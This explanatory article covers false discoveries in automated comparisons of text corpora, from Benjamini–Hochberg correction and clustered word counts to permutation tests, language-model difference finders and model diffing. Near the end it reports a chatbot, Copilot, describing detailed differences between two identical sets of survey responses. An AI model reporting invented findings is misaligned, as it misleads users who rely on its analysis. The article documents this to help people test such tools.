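# False discoveries when automatically describing differences between text corpora

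## How a reported difference between two corpora can be false

A corpus is a collection of texts that an analyst treats as a sample from some larger source, such as the reports that patients file after taking a drug or the answers that a chatbot gives to its users. Analysts compare two corpora to find what occurs more often in one source than in the other. They have long done this by counting words. Newer tools measure thousands of features of each text (a feature is anything measurable on a single text), or show a language model some texts from each corpus and collect the differences it proposes. Both methods produce a list of reported differences, but the analyst can't tell from the list alone which are real and which are accidental.

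*Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the task with two drugs. A doctor has one corpus of patients' self-reported reactions to drug A and another of reactions to drug B, and wants to compare the side effects. A typical output would be that patients on drug A more often "mention feelings of paranoia". This is a natural-language hypothesis, which combines a statement that is true or false of any single text with the claim that the statement holds more often in one corpus. The earlier *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022) used statements that compare two texts, such as "is longer in sentence length". It took pairs of texts, one from each corpus, and scored each statement by how well it identified which text came from which corpus.

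Demand for such tools is broad. Zhong and colleagues collected 675 comparison problems from business, the social sciences, the humanities, health and machine learning. The pairs include airline reviews by first-class and economy passengers, policies of the Trump and Obama administrations, and doctors' notes on patients with and without pneumonia. Some pairs consist of texts written by two language models, and this use has since grown into a small field called "model diffing". Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, explain that the field is needed because a standard evaluation of an AI model can detect only what its designers thought to measure, so it misses unexpected changes between versions. They gave the same prompts to two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found, among other undocumented changes, that the newer version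 used far more tables.

### Null hypothesis, p-value and power

Suppose the doctor has 1,000 reports for each drug, and 61 of the reports on drug A mention paranoia, compared with 40 of those on drug B. The null hypothesis is that, among all the patients who might have written, the share who mention paranoia is the same for both drugs. Even if that is true, two samples will rarely match exactly. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a gap at least as large as the one observed. One way to compute it is label shuffling, in which the doctor mixes the 2,000 reports, splits them at random into two piles of 1,000, counts the reports that mention paranoia in each pile, and repeats this many times. About 4% of the splits produce a gap of 21 or more, so the p-value is about 0.04. This is below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance, so the doctor reports a difference.

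The probability that the difference is an accident can be very different from the p-value of 0.04. How often significant results are wrong also depends on the share of tested features that really differ and on the power of the test, which is the probability that it detects a real difference. *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* (Colquhoun, 2014) works through an example of 1,000 tests, of which 100 concern real effects. At 80% power, the tests detect 80 of these. At a 5% threshold, they also flag 45 of the 900 cases with no real effect, so 36% of the significant results are false. If half of the tests concern real effects, the figure drops to 6%.

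Comparisons of corpora tend to produce a high share of false findings, because the tools test whatever they can measure. Suppose a tool tests 1,000 features at the 5% level, and 50 of them really differ between the sources. At 80% power, the analyst finds 40 of the 50 on average. The other 950 features produce an average of 950 × 0.05 = 47.5 false findings, so about 54% of the reported differences are false even though every test was run correctly. If the corpora are small and power is only 20%, the analyst finds just 10 real differences alongside the 47.5 false ones, and 83% of the reported differences are false. Ioannidis (2005) argues in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* that research findings in general are less likely to be true when studies are small and when researchers test many relationships with little preselection.

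A false discovery, then, is a reported difference for which the null hypothesis is in fact true. There are two common ways to put a number on the danger. The family-wise error rate is the probability of making at least one false discovery among all the tests run. For ten independent tests of true null hypotheses at the 5% level it is already 40%, and for 950 it is practically 100%. The false discovery rate, or FDR, is the expected share of false discoveries among the differences reported, and counts as zero when the analyst reports nothing. (Colquhoun used the same term for series of single tests. A year later Colquhoun (2015), in *Response to comment by Loiselle & Ramchandra (2015)*, conceded that this might have been a mistake, since people who test many hypotheses at once already used it in their own context.)

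The FDR is usually the more useful number for someone who wants a list of leads and can tolerate a few false ones. It can be high in practice. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured rates from about 0.4 to 0.95 for several methods in which one language model searches for behaviour patterns in another without statistical safeguards.

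Held-out texts, which the analyst sets aside before the search and uses only to test its findings, give some protection against false differences. Zhong and colleagues reserved half of each corpus, and Kempf and colleagues reserved 500 prompts. This helps because a search picks out whatever stands out in the texts it covers, including chance differences, which have no tendency to recur in fresh texts. Fresh texts also give a fairer estimate of how large a difference is. In Colquhoun's simulations of a true difference of 1, the results that reached significance averaged 1.14, because overestimates pass the threshold more easily. But if an analyst tests 200 hypotheses on the held-out texts, some false ones may still pass by chance, and the protection weakens if the analyst reuses the same texts over repeated rounds of revision.

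### Three rules for ten p-values

Suppose the doctor tests ten features and gets the p-values below, with paranoia in sixth place. The simplest rule compares each p-value with 0.05. The Bonferroni correction divides that threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/10 = 0.005. The third rule comes from *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995), the paper that defined the FDR. It sets a limit for each p-value according to its rank: 0.005 for the smallest, 0.010 for the next, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest.

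| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Uncorrected (0.05) | Benjamini–Hochberg | Bonferroni (0.005) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | report | report | report |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | report | report | report |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | report | report | – |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.020 | report | report | – |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | report | report | – |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.030 | report | – | – |
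| 7 | 0.2 | 0.035 | – | – | – |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0.040 | – | – | – |
| 9 | 0.6 | 0.045 | – | – | – |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.050 | – | – | – |

The doctor reports six differences without correction and two with the Bonferroni correction. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure starts at the bottom of the table and moves up until it reaches a p-value at or below its limit. Ranks ten to six fail. Rank five passes because 0.024 is below 0.025, so the doctor reports the top five features. The four features above rank five don't have to meet their own limits. If the third p-value had been 0.016, just over its limit of 0.015, the doctor would still have reported that feature.

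Benjamini and Hochberg prove that the sliding limits are equivalent to a rule that is easier to understand. If the doctor reports everything up to some cut-off, chance alone produces, on average, at most ten times that cut-off in false findings. A cut-off of 0.024 gives 0.24 expected false findings for five reported, a ratio of 4.8%. Raising it to 0.04 to include paranoia gives 0.4 for six, or 6.7%. The procedure picks the cut-off that yields the most findings while keeping this ratio within 5%.

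The uncorrected threshold limits the error rate of each test, but not the share of the list that is false. Bonferroni keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5%. Each true null hypothesis has at most a 0.5% chance of being rejected, and there are at most ten of them, so the chance of rejecting any of them is at most 10 × 0.5% = 5%. This holds however the tests depend on one another. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps the FDR at or below 5% under certain conditions on that dependence. A rule that controls the family-wise error rate also controls the FDR, but the converse is not always true. If there are no real differences, the two rates are equal.

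Stricter thresholds miss more real differences. In the example of 1,000 features with 50 real differences, if the tests are independent and their statistics normally distributed, the Bonferroni threshold of 0.00005 lowers the power of the test from 80% to about 10%, so the analyst finds about five of the 50. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure gives a cut-off of roughly 0.00075 and finds about 14 real differences, with fewer than one false finding on average. Without correction, the analyst would find 40 real differences but could not distinguish them from the 47 or so false ones.

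The choice of correction can affect an important conclusion, as an example from Benjamini and Hochberg shows. A trial compared two heart attack treatments on 15 outcomes, and nine of the p-values were below 0.05. With the Bonferroni correction, only three differences remain significant, and they concern allergic reactions and bleeding. Benjamini–Hochberg also keeps a fourth, the difference in mortality, which had a p-value of 0.0095.

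Zhong and colleagues' system produced 3,296 discoveries about text corpora, far more than they could afford to have people check. They hand-picked 21, paid crowdworkers to judge held-out texts, and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at a false discovery rate of 10%, which left 13. If the procedure's assumptions hold, about one of those 13 should be false. This guarantee covers only the 21 discoveries they tested, not the other 3,275.

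### When the tests depend on one another

The 1995 proof covers independent tests, but features of text are hardly ever independent. A report that mentions a hospital, for example, is also likely to mention nurses and pain. Later work extended the guarantee to positive regression dependence, which roughly means that when the p-value of one true null hypothesis is high, the other p-values tend to be high too. Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli's version holds under any dependence. It divides the level by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests, which makes it much stricter. For ten tests the divisor is 2.93, and in the example above only the p-value of 0.0005 remains significant, one fewer than under Bonferroni. For 1,000 tests the divisor is about 7.5.

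An analyst comparing corpora seldom knows in advance which will have more of a feature, and so uses two-sided tests, which detect a difference in either direction. Benjamini–Hochberg can fail to control the FDR for such tests when the statistics are normally distributed and correlated. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) proves this with a counterexample, after about twenty years in which statisticians widely believed the opposite. In the counterexample, 96% of the null hypotheses are true, and one hidden factor moves the statistics of the true nulls in one direction and those of the real effects in the other. Some values of the factor raise the number of rejections just when the null statistics are unusually spread out. As a result, the FDR exceeds 1.04% when the procedure is set to keep it to 1%. The AI model GPT-5.6 Pro found the proof in about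 90 minutes, and Dobriban checked it.

An excess of 0.04 percentage points over the nominal false discovery rate is small, but Lei (2026) shows in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* that the excess can be larger. At a nominal 5%, the worst case is at least 6.3% for two-sided tests and 8.1% for one-sided ones, and as the nominal level shrinks, the true rate can exceed it by any factor. These figures come from designs chosen to inflate the rate, and the correlations in real data seem to affect the average less. Sun (2026) reports in *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not* that a typical correlation of 0.1 between tests changes the average share of false discoveries by only about 1% of its nominal value, at least where the procedure rejects a sizeable fraction of the hypotheses.

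The guarantee is an average over many datasets, but an analyst has only one. In the same setting, Sun finds that the share of false discoveries varies between datasets with a standard deviation of about 60% of the nominal value. Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*, studied the case where no real differences exist. They shuffled the labels of real biological datasets thousands of times and applied Benjamini–Hochberg to each shuffled dataset. For data on DNA methylation, a chemical marking of genes, more than 95% of the shuffled datasets gave no findings, as the guarantee requires. In the rest, false findings sometimes made up a fifth of all features. With metabolite measurements, which are more strongly correlated, the figure reached about 85%. These data are not text, but the mechanism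 only needs features that rise and fall together, so a comparison of corpora with such features can also report hundreds of differences that are all false.

### Five ways to be wrong

The errors discussed so far arise by chance when many hypotheses are tested. A reported difference can also be wrong because the test used the wrong sampling unit, because the verifier (the model or person that checks a hypothesis on many texts) misjudged the texts, because the description does not match the feature tested, or because a real difference has a different cause than the analyst assumes. Correcting for the number of tests addresses only the errors due to chance. Chance, a wrong sampling unit and a misjudging verifier can each produce false discoveries in the strict sense, since the sources may not differ on the feature tested. In the other two cases, the difference is real but is described or explained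 wrongly.

Even for chance differences, a correction for multiple tests works only if the analyst counts every test they ran. Someone who tries four prompts or three definitions of "paranoia" and reports only the one that worked has run more tests than they list.

The sampling unit is whatever was sampled independently, which may be an author rather than a document. If one patient on drug A writes every week and accounts for 15 of the 61 reports of paranoia, the doctor does not have 61 independent reports, and a test that treats them as independent gives a p-value that is too small. Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg do not correct for this, because both assume that the p-values they are given are valid.

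If a verifier has the same error rates on both corpora, its mistakes shrink real differences but do not create false ones on average. Suppose it recognises a fraction s of the texts that mention paranoia and wrongly accepts a fraction f of those that do not. If the true shares in the two corpora are a and b, the measured gap is (s − f)(a − b) on average. With s at 0.9 and f at 0.05, the gap shrinks by 15%, but it remains zero when there is no true difference. Unequal error rates can create a false difference. Suppose no patient on either drug mentions paranoia, but those on drug A write more about ordinary worry, and the verifier wrongly accepts 10% of their reports against 5% of the others. With 1,000 reports for each drug, the p-value is below 0.00005, small enough to pass a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 features. Collecting more reports would lower the p-value further without correcting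 the error.

Over the 13 discoveries of Zhong and colleagues, the gaps estimated by their language-model verifier had a rank correlation of 71% with those from human ratings, which they call informative yet unreliable. For the statement that reviews of a low-price airline more often mention "lack of legroom", the estimated gap was 38 percentage points from the model's ratings and 16 from the human ratings. Some shrinkage would occur even with a perfect verifier, because the model scored the texts used in the search and the humans scored held-out ones. Human raters can also be biased. Zhong and colleagues warn that raters who associate women with family life may see family in women's texts where it is absent. Counting a feature directly, when possible, is a much firmer check. Kempf and colleagues counted tables in the Gemini answers and found them in 0.7% of the older version's and 13.9% of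 the newer version's. These counts agree reasonably well with the 11.4% of cases in which their language-model judge had seen a difference.

Descriptions go wrong most easily when the tool tests something other than words. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares corpora using a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a language model's internal representation of a text as a few active features out of thousands. The one they used had about 61,500 labelled features. A language model writes each label after seeing ten phrases that activate the feature and ten that do not, so the label is an informed guess about what the feature responds to. Because some labels are bad, Jiang and colleagues had the 200 features with the largest differences relabelled before drawing conclusions. In a test where they had asked a model to answer in an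 "organized" tone, one of the top features was labelled "Q/A transition points in educational content". The feature's frequency did differ, but a reader who trusted the label would have thought the difference was in educational content. A milder problem is a description at an unhelpful level of detail. For the change in Gemini's answers, Kempf and colleagues got "uses tables" from one method and more pipe and hyphen characters, the symbols that draw a table in plain text, from another.

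A difference can be real, correctly tested and correctly described, and still mislead. Patients on drug A may mention paranoia more often because doctors prescribe it to people who were already anxious. Randomly assigning patients to drugs would settle this, but no statistical analysis of the texts can. Zhong and colleagues found that women mention children or family more often than men when they describe happy moments. This doesn't show that family matters more to women's happiness, since women may mention people of all kinds more often. An analyst comparing AI models can give both the same prompts, which rules out differences caused by what users asked, but the results can still mislead. Kempf and colleagues compared a model with a copy trained to assume, without saying so, that its user is a woman. Both methods they tested correctly reported that the copy gave shorter and less detailed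 answers, but this was a side effect of the training, and neither method found the assumption about the user.

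## Word frequencies compared between random halves of one corpus

Counting words is the oldest automatic way to compare two corpora. Linguists use it to find the vocabulary that distinguishes one dialect, decade or group of authors from another. Many of their software tools use a test that treats every word as an independent observation, like a doctor who counts 15 reports from one patient as if they came from 15 patients. Several researchers have measured how many false differences this produces by dividing one corpus at random, so that any difference between the parts is due to chance, and counting the words the test still flags.

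### The two-by-two table

In *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora*, Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues (2016) compared 203 prose fiction texts by men with 206 by women. All the texts came from the British National Corpus, a collection of about 100 million words of British English. The counts of the name "Matilda" in each group form the table that the standard test needs.

| | Texts by men | Texts by women | Total |
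|---|---|---|---|
| "Matilda" | 408 | 169 | 577 |
| All other words | about 7.2 million | about 8.4 million | about 15.6 million |

The test compares each observed count, O, with the count E that the analyst would expect if men and women used the name at the same rate:

E = (row total × column total) / grand total

Men wrote about 46% of the words, so the expected counts are 267 for the men and 310 for the women. Two statistics are in common use for measuring how far the table departs from these expectations. Each is a sum over the four cells:

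chi-squared: χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

log-likelihood: G² = 2 Σ O × ln(O / E)

Some versions of chi-squared first subtract 0.5 from the gap between O and E, which makes the test slightly stricter. Ted Dunning introduced the log-likelihood version to linguists in 1993 because chi-squared is inaccurate when the expected counts are below about five. For "Matilda", the two statistics are close, at 139 and 141.

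If the words of both corpora were drawn independently from sources that use a given word at the same rate, either statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time and 7.88 about 0.5% of the time. Analysts therefore use these values as cut-offs. A score of 139 is so far above them that an analyst would report with great confidence that male novelists use the name more.

The conclusion is unfounded. All 408 occurrences in the men's fiction come from one text, which presumably has a character called Matilda. Four of the women's texts contain the name, with 155, 11, 2 and 1 occurrences. Lijffijt and colleagues applied three tests that compare the frequencies text by text and got p-values from 0.19 to 0.78.

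### What random splits show

One name could be an unlucky case, so Kilgarriff (2005), in *Language is never, ever, ever, random*, tested how common the problem is. The paper randomly split the 820 written texts in the British National Corpus that had at least 20,000 words into two corpora with equal numbers of texts. It then calculated an "error term" for each word, (|O − E| − 0.5)² / E, where O and E are the word's observed and expected counts in one corpus. This is what that corpus contributes to the word's chi-squared score. Shuffling individual words instead of whole texts would give an average of 0.5, but the actual averages were much higher, especially for common words.

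| Words, ranked by frequency | Mean error term (0.5 expected) |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | 18.76 |
| 41–80 | 10.71 |
| 321–640 | 5.30 |
| 5,121–10,240 | 4.53 |
| 40,961–81,920 | 1.15 |

An error term of 3.94 is enough for significance at the 0.5% level. The average error term was above that in every frequency band down to the 10,240th word, even though the two corpora came from the same source.

Stefan Gries, another corpus linguist, objected that Kilgarriff had made only one split, which might have been unusual by chance, and had not corrected for the number of words tested. Bestgen addressed both objections in *Inadequacy of the chi-squared test to examine vocabulary differences between corpora*, starting from a study in which Oakes and Farrow had compared English texts from Australia, Britain, India, New Zealand and the United States. They ran 509,920 tests and used a Bonferroni threshold of about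 0.000000002, which should keep the family-wise error rate at 0.1%. They also rejected words that occurred in too few parts of a corpus or too unevenly across them.

Bestgen shuffled the texts among the five corpora 10,000 times and repeated the analysis each time. The procedure was designed to have a one in a thousand chance of making any error, so about ten of the shuffles should have produced any significant words. All of them did, with an average of 170 words and never fewer than 119. Without the rule against unevenly spread words, the average was 577. The true labels gave about 1,050 significant words, so Bestgen estimates that 16% of them may be due to chance. That estimate is probably a little too high, because some of the words that pass the test after shuffling really do differ between the countries and would not be false discoveries in the original comparison.

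A stricter cut-off does not solve the problem. Bestgen raised it until only ten of the 10,000 shuffles gave a significant word, and just 31 words from the real comparison still passed. The words that no longer passed included "center", "color" and "behavior", which are obviously American spellings. A single cut-off can't work well for all words, because one high enough for the most unevenly spread words is far too high for the rest.

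Mildenberger (2023), in *Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests*, found similar problems in transcripts of Irish parliamentary debates. The two corpora were 925 transcripts from 1991–2000 and 919 from 2001–2010, which together contained 193,170 different words. The log-likelihood test flagged about 40% of the words as significantly different between the decades at the 5% level, and 29% at the 1% level. Mildenberger then shuffled the transcripts' decade labels 100 times. At the 5% level, a valid test would have flagged 5% of the words on average, but the log-likelihood test flagged many more in most of the shuffles. Some of the original 40% must reflect real changes in what politicians talked about, but the test can't identify which words those are.

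When there is no real difference, a valid test gives a p-value below 0.05 in 5% of random splits, below 0.5 in half of them, and so on. Lijffijt and colleagues checked for this pattern directly, using the first 2,000 words of each fiction text. They randomly chose two groups of 200 texts 500 times, and each time computed a p-value for each of 3,302 words that occurred at least 50 times. With chi-squared, the p-values of 57.6% of the words clearly departed from the pattern, and with log-likelihood 65% did. These are shares of words with unreliable p-values, not false-positive rates. With three tests that use one frequency per text, only 3.6% to 4.8% of the words departed from the pattern, all of them infrequent and unevenly spread.

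When the experiment was repeated with individual words shuffled instead of texts, none of the words had p-values that were too low under chi-squared, and only 3.9% did under log-likelihood. Both formulas therefore work well enough on independent words, but fail on real corpora because of how words are arranged in texts.

### Words come in clusters

A word that has appeared once in a text is likely to appear there again, because the text is about something and has a particular author and style. A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that all texts have the same length, and that an analyst splits them at random into two equal halves. If the word's occurrences were scattered independently, chi-squared would average about 1. With whole texts, it averages about

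(variance of the word's count per text) / (mean of the word's count per text)

For a word scattered at random this ratio is 1, but for a clustered word it can be very large. Kilgarriff's figure of 18.76 for the ten most common words, against an expected 0.5, corresponds to a ratio of nearly 40. The number of texts does not appear in the formula, so collecting more of them does not reduce the error, although Bestgen notes that several researchers had suggested the problem would be milder in very large corpora.

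The extreme case is a word that occurs in only one text. Oakes and Farrow found that "thalidomide" was among the most typical words of British English according to chi-squared, although all 55 occurrences came from a single text. Any split of such a corpus that keeps each text whole puts all 55 in the same half. If the halves are equal in size, chi-squared is always 55, and the p-value is about one in ten trillion. The log-likelihood test gives false positives with even fewer occurrences. A word that occurs three times, all in one text, scores 4.16 in every equal split and so always passes the 5% cut-off. Most words in a large vocabulary are rare, so many of them can produce false positives in this way.

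Common words also differ in "burstiness", the tendency to occur in bursts with long gaps between them, which Lijffijt, Papapetrou and colleagues studied in *Analyzing Word Frequencies in Large Text Corpora using Inter-arrival Times and Bootstrapping*. In the British National Corpus, "for" and "I" each occur about 870,000 to 880,000 times, but "for" is spread fairly evenly, whereas "I" fills some texts and hardly appears in others. They calculated how often each word would have to occur in a 2,000-word text to be unusually frequent at the 1% level. A test that assumes words occur independently gives a threshold of 29 for both. A bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole texts at random to see how much a frequency varies, gives 37 for "for" and 110 for "I". For the hesitation "er", the threshold rises from 7 to 54.

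The same paper compared three two-year periods of the newspaper *San Francisco Call* between 1900 and 1909. At the 0.1% level, the word-by-word test flagged 373 words as unusually frequent in one of the periods, and the bootstrap flagged 185. The paper describes about half of the word-by-word test's findings as false positives. Nobody knows which words really changed in frequency, so this fraction measures how much the two methods disagree and is less direct evidence of false positives than a random split would give.

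The extra findings can look convincing. In the comparison of male and female novelists, Lijffijt and colleagues list 53 very common words that were significant with chi-squared but not with the bootstrap, both after Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Men appeared to use "back", "down", "out" and "up" more often, which a researcher could easily have attributed to men's interest in spatial orientation. Men also appeared to use "I" more, with a chi-squared p-value below 0.0001 but a bootstrap p-value of 0.52. The chi-squared results are not evidence that any of the 53 differences are real, although a few may be real but too small for the bootstrap to detect.

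### Shuffling documents

The obvious remedy is to use a test in which the document is the unit. A t-test on the frequencies per text is one option. Another is the permutation test, which computes a p-value by label shuffling, as the doctor did with the reports on the two drugs. Mildenberger sets it out for word frequencies roughly as follows:

1. For each document, record how often the word occurs and how many words there are in total.
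2. Calculate a score for the difference between the two corpora. This can be the log-likelihood score or something easier to interpret, such as the log-ratio, which is the base-2 logarithm of the word's frequency in one corpus divided by its frequency in the other.
3. Shuffle the labels of the documents, keeping the number of documents in each corpus the same. Every document stays whole, so the clusters of words stay intact.
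4. Calculate the score again with the shuffled labels.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times.
6. Count the shuffles that gave a score at least as large as the real one, add 1, and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1. This is the p-value.

Adding 1 in the last step counts the true labels as one of the shuffles. This keeps the p-value above zero and ensures that, when the null hypothesis is true, the chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less is at most 5%, however few shuffles the analyst runs. The analyst doesn't have to assume a particular distribution for word counts, because the shuffles measure how much each word's score varies by chance. Two words with the same log-likelihood score can have very different p-values if one is more clustered than the other.

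Koplenig (2019), in *A non-parametric significance test to compare corpora*, gives an example with two speeches of three pages each. The pages of one contain 70, 74 and 72 different words, and those of the other 67, 69 and 71, so the averages differ by 3. There are 20 ways to divide the six pages into two groups of three, and two of them give a difference of at least 3 in the same direction. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10. Even if the first speech had the three highest counts, the p-value would be 1/20, so a comparison with three pages per speech can never give a p-value below 0.05.

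Comparing more words requires more shuffles, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/(N + 1) for N shuffles, or twice that for a two-sided test that doubles the smaller one-sided p-value. With 999 shuffles, this minimum is 0.001 or 0.002, which is low enough for testing one word but not thousands. Testing all 193,170 words in the Irish debates with a Bonferroni correction at 5% requires p-values below 0.00000026, and therefore about 3.9 million shuffles for one-sided tests or 7.7 million for two-sided tests. For the threshold that Oakes and Farrow used, Bestgen gives the number as 509,920,000. Benjamini–Hochberg can require far fewer shuffles. If 1,000 of the Irish words had scores that no shuffle matched, about 3,900 shuffles would be enough to report them all. Mildenberger saves time by running a few thousand shuffles for every word and continuing only for words with small p-values.

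More computing can't make a word significant if it occurs in too few documents. If a word occurs in k documents, all in the same corpus, and the corpora are about equal in size, a random shuffle puts them all in that corpus again with a probability of roughly 1 in 2ᵏ. In the Irish example, a word would have to occur in about 22 transcripts, all from the same decade, to pass the Bonferroni threshold even in a one-sided test. This rules out most of the vocabulary. Before looking at the labels, an analyst can drop words that occur in only a few documents, which reduces the number of tests and relaxes the threshold.

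The test's null hypothesis is that documents in the two corpora come from the same distribution, both in how often they contain the word and in how long they are. If one corpus has systematically longer documents, the test can reject this hypothesis even if the word is equally frequent in both. Mildenberger therefore advises against using the simple version to compare, for example, poems with short stories. If both corpora contain tweets and newspaper articles, the analyst can shuffle the labels within each type.

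Shuffling the wrong unit brings back the original error in a milder form. Koplenig compared the complete works of Jane Austen and William Shakespeare by cutting them into pages and shuffling these. For the word "woman", the p-value was 0.002 with pages of 100 words, 0.004 with 250, 0.012 with 1,000 and 0.045 with 10,000. This steady rise suggests that neighbouring pages are not independent, since pages from the same novel or play share characters and a plot. If so, the smaller p-values are too small, and shuffling whole works would be safer than Koplenig's approach of treating page length as a free choice and trying several values. For the same reason, an analyst with many documents by each author should consider shuffling authors.

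### The dispute over significance testing

Kilgarriff argues from the random split that people never choose words at random, so the null hypothesis is never true of language. Any test, not just the one linguists were using, will therefore reject it once there is enough data. On this view, a significant result mainly shows that the corpus was large. Kilgarriff compares this to supermarket purchases. There is no obvious reason why people who buy cat food should be more or less likely to buy shoe polish, but both purchases may depend slightly on the weather, the day of the week or the shopper's income. Such a connection won't show up in a thousand shopping trips but probably will in a billion.

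This argument makes two claims that need separate answers. The first is that the null hypothesis is never exactly true when the corpora have different sources. The second is that the test is miscalibrated, meaning that it rejects true null hypotheses more often than it should. Kilgarriff's experiment supports only the second. Kilgarriff split the same 820 texts into halves at random, so the null hypothesis was true, and a calibrated test would have rejected it for 5% of words at the 5% level however large the corpus. Lijffijt and colleagues make a similar point in defence of testing. They agree that words are not independent, but reply that other tests rest on more credible assumptions.

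The claim that the null hypothesis is never exactly true is plausible for real comparisons, and using a calibrated test doesn't change that. If 50.5% of the documents in one source contain a word and 50% in another, the difference becomes significant at the 1% level with about 270,000 documents in total. The difference is real, so it isn't strictly a false discovery, but few people would care about it. The remedy is to look at the size of the difference as well as its p-value. Gries recommended measures of effect size in a 2005 reply to Kilgarriff, and Mildenberger advises using significance to decide which words to keep and the log-ratio to rank them.

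Gries's reply also defended significance tests, arguing that they work better with a correction for multiple testing. Gries (2010) summed up the result in a later mailing-list post, *Help in Applying Appropriate Statistical Test and Its Interpretation*, writing that corrected p-values "sometimes do *exactly* what they're supposed to do". Bestgen's experiment shows that correction is not enough for corpora made up of many texts, because every shuffle still gave more than a hundred false findings after the Bonferroni correction. Gries has also argued for resampling whole texts, and Mildenberger's permutation test builds on those proposals.

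Koplenig (2019), in *Against statistical significance testing in corpus linguistics*, rejects Kilgarriff's reasoning but reaches the same conclusion. Koplenig points out that a test requires the researcher to choose texts at random from the population of interest, not that people choose their words at random. Corpus linguists can't sample this way, because nobody has a list of everything said and written in English, and nobody could record it all without changing how people talk. Compilers instead aim for a sensible balance of different kinds of text, and that balance can cause errors that a p-value doesn't measure. About 10% of the British National Corpus is speech. Passive constructions occur 12.1 times per 1,000 words in its written part and 4.2 times in its spoken part, which gives an estimate of about 11 for British English as a whole. If 90% of real usage is speech, as may well be the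 case, the figure would be about 5.

That objection limits what a significant result means, but it doesn't excuse a test that fails on random halves. Koplenig's other paper recommends permutation tests, with the p-value interpreted only as a measure of how unusual the actual division of the texts is among all possible divisions, not as evidence about texts outside the corpus. This is often enough for an analyst who wants to know whether a difference is more than an accident of how the texts were divided. A claim about English, or about men and women, needs a further argument that the texts are representative.

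### Token patterns in the outputs of language models

Part of this dispute does not arise for text from language models, because the source is well defined for a given model and prompt, and an analyst can draw as many independent outputs as needed. Random variation is still a problem, because a model normally picks each word partly by chance and so gives different answers to the same prompt. *What's the Difference?* (Hedderich, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Spotlight, a method meant to separate this variation from systematic differences between two prompts or two models. Spotlight looks for token patterns, sets of words or word pieces that occur together in more outputs of one group than of the other. A person then reads the outputs that contain these patterns.

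In one demonstration, a Llama model wrote short stories about a day in the life of a doctor. The doctor was a woman in 73% of the stories. When the surname Smith was added to the prompt, Spotlight found the pattern "He, he", and a closer look showed that 99% of the doctors were men.

Spotlight finds its patterns with an algorithm called Premise. *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors* (Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues, 2021) introduced Premise to describe the mistakes text classifiers make. Premise records only whether a pattern occurs in a text, so a story that contains "he" forty times counts once. Repetition within a text therefore can't inflate the evidence as it does in the two-by-two table.

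Premise uses data compression to decide which patterns to keep. Suppose a sender has to tell a receiver which texts contain a certain word, and the receiver already knows which group each text belongs to. If the word is much more common in one group, sending a separate list for each group takes fewer bits than sending one list for all the texts. Naming the pattern also takes bits, so Premise keeps a pattern only if it shortens the whole message.

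This rule is strict. In the example of the two drugs, where 61 and 40 of 1,000 reports mentioned paranoia, separate lists save about 7 bits, but identifying one word in a vocabulary of 4,000 takes about 12, so Premise would discard the difference. A saving of 7 bits means that randomly shuffling the labels would produce exactly this division of the reports about once in 2⁷, or 128, attempts. To save 12 bits, the division must be rarer than about one in 4,000. Because naming a word takes more bits when the vocabulary is larger, the rule works much like a Bonferroni correction, although it does not guarantee an error rate.

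Hedderich and colleagues tested Premise on data with known differences. They generated many outputs from a single prompt, split them in half, and altered words in one or both halves. In stories about doctors, half of the characters in one group were men, and the share in the other group varied. With 100 stories per group, Premise detected the difference when the share was 70% or more but missed it at 60%. At 80%, it needed 50 stories per group and failed with ten. In emails from students to professors, where the altered phrases had up to ten tokens, about 90% of the patterns it reported were correct, counting partial matches. Every test included a difference to find, so the results don't show how many patterns Premise would report for two unaltered halves.

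People who compare such texts by reading them have no protection of this kind. Hedderich and colleagues showed about 50 participants two groups of ten short texts about a farm's harvest, which differed systematically only in the crops they mentioned. Without a token pattern to help them, only 25% noticed the crops, and 54% reported other differences, which were just random variation.

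## Chatbots asked to compare identical sets of survey responses

The people who compared two groups of harvest texts mistook real but random variation for a pattern. A chatbot can also report a difference that appears nowhere in the texts. Many office workers now give an assistant such as Microsoft Copilot a spreadsheet of survey responses and ask how the groups differ. The assistant may write and run code that counts things, or it may just produce text that reads like an analysis, and the user often can't tell which. In May 2026, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski described a simple way to test such answers in *Real signals or artificial stereotypes?*, by giving the chatbot the same set of responses for each group.

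### The same responses under different country labels

Kucharski created 2,000 simulated responses about emotions and labelled them "UK". He copied all 2,000, labelled the copies "US", mixed the two sets and asked Copilot, "How do US and UK differ in their responses?" Copilot answered that they differ "mainly in tone, intensity, and wording style", and described the differences in detail.

None of this can be true of the data, because any count that depends only on the text, whether of words, exclamation marks or expressions of anger, must be the same for both countries. Unlike random halves of a corpus, the two groups don't differ even by chance, so a permutation test would give every feature a p-value of 1.

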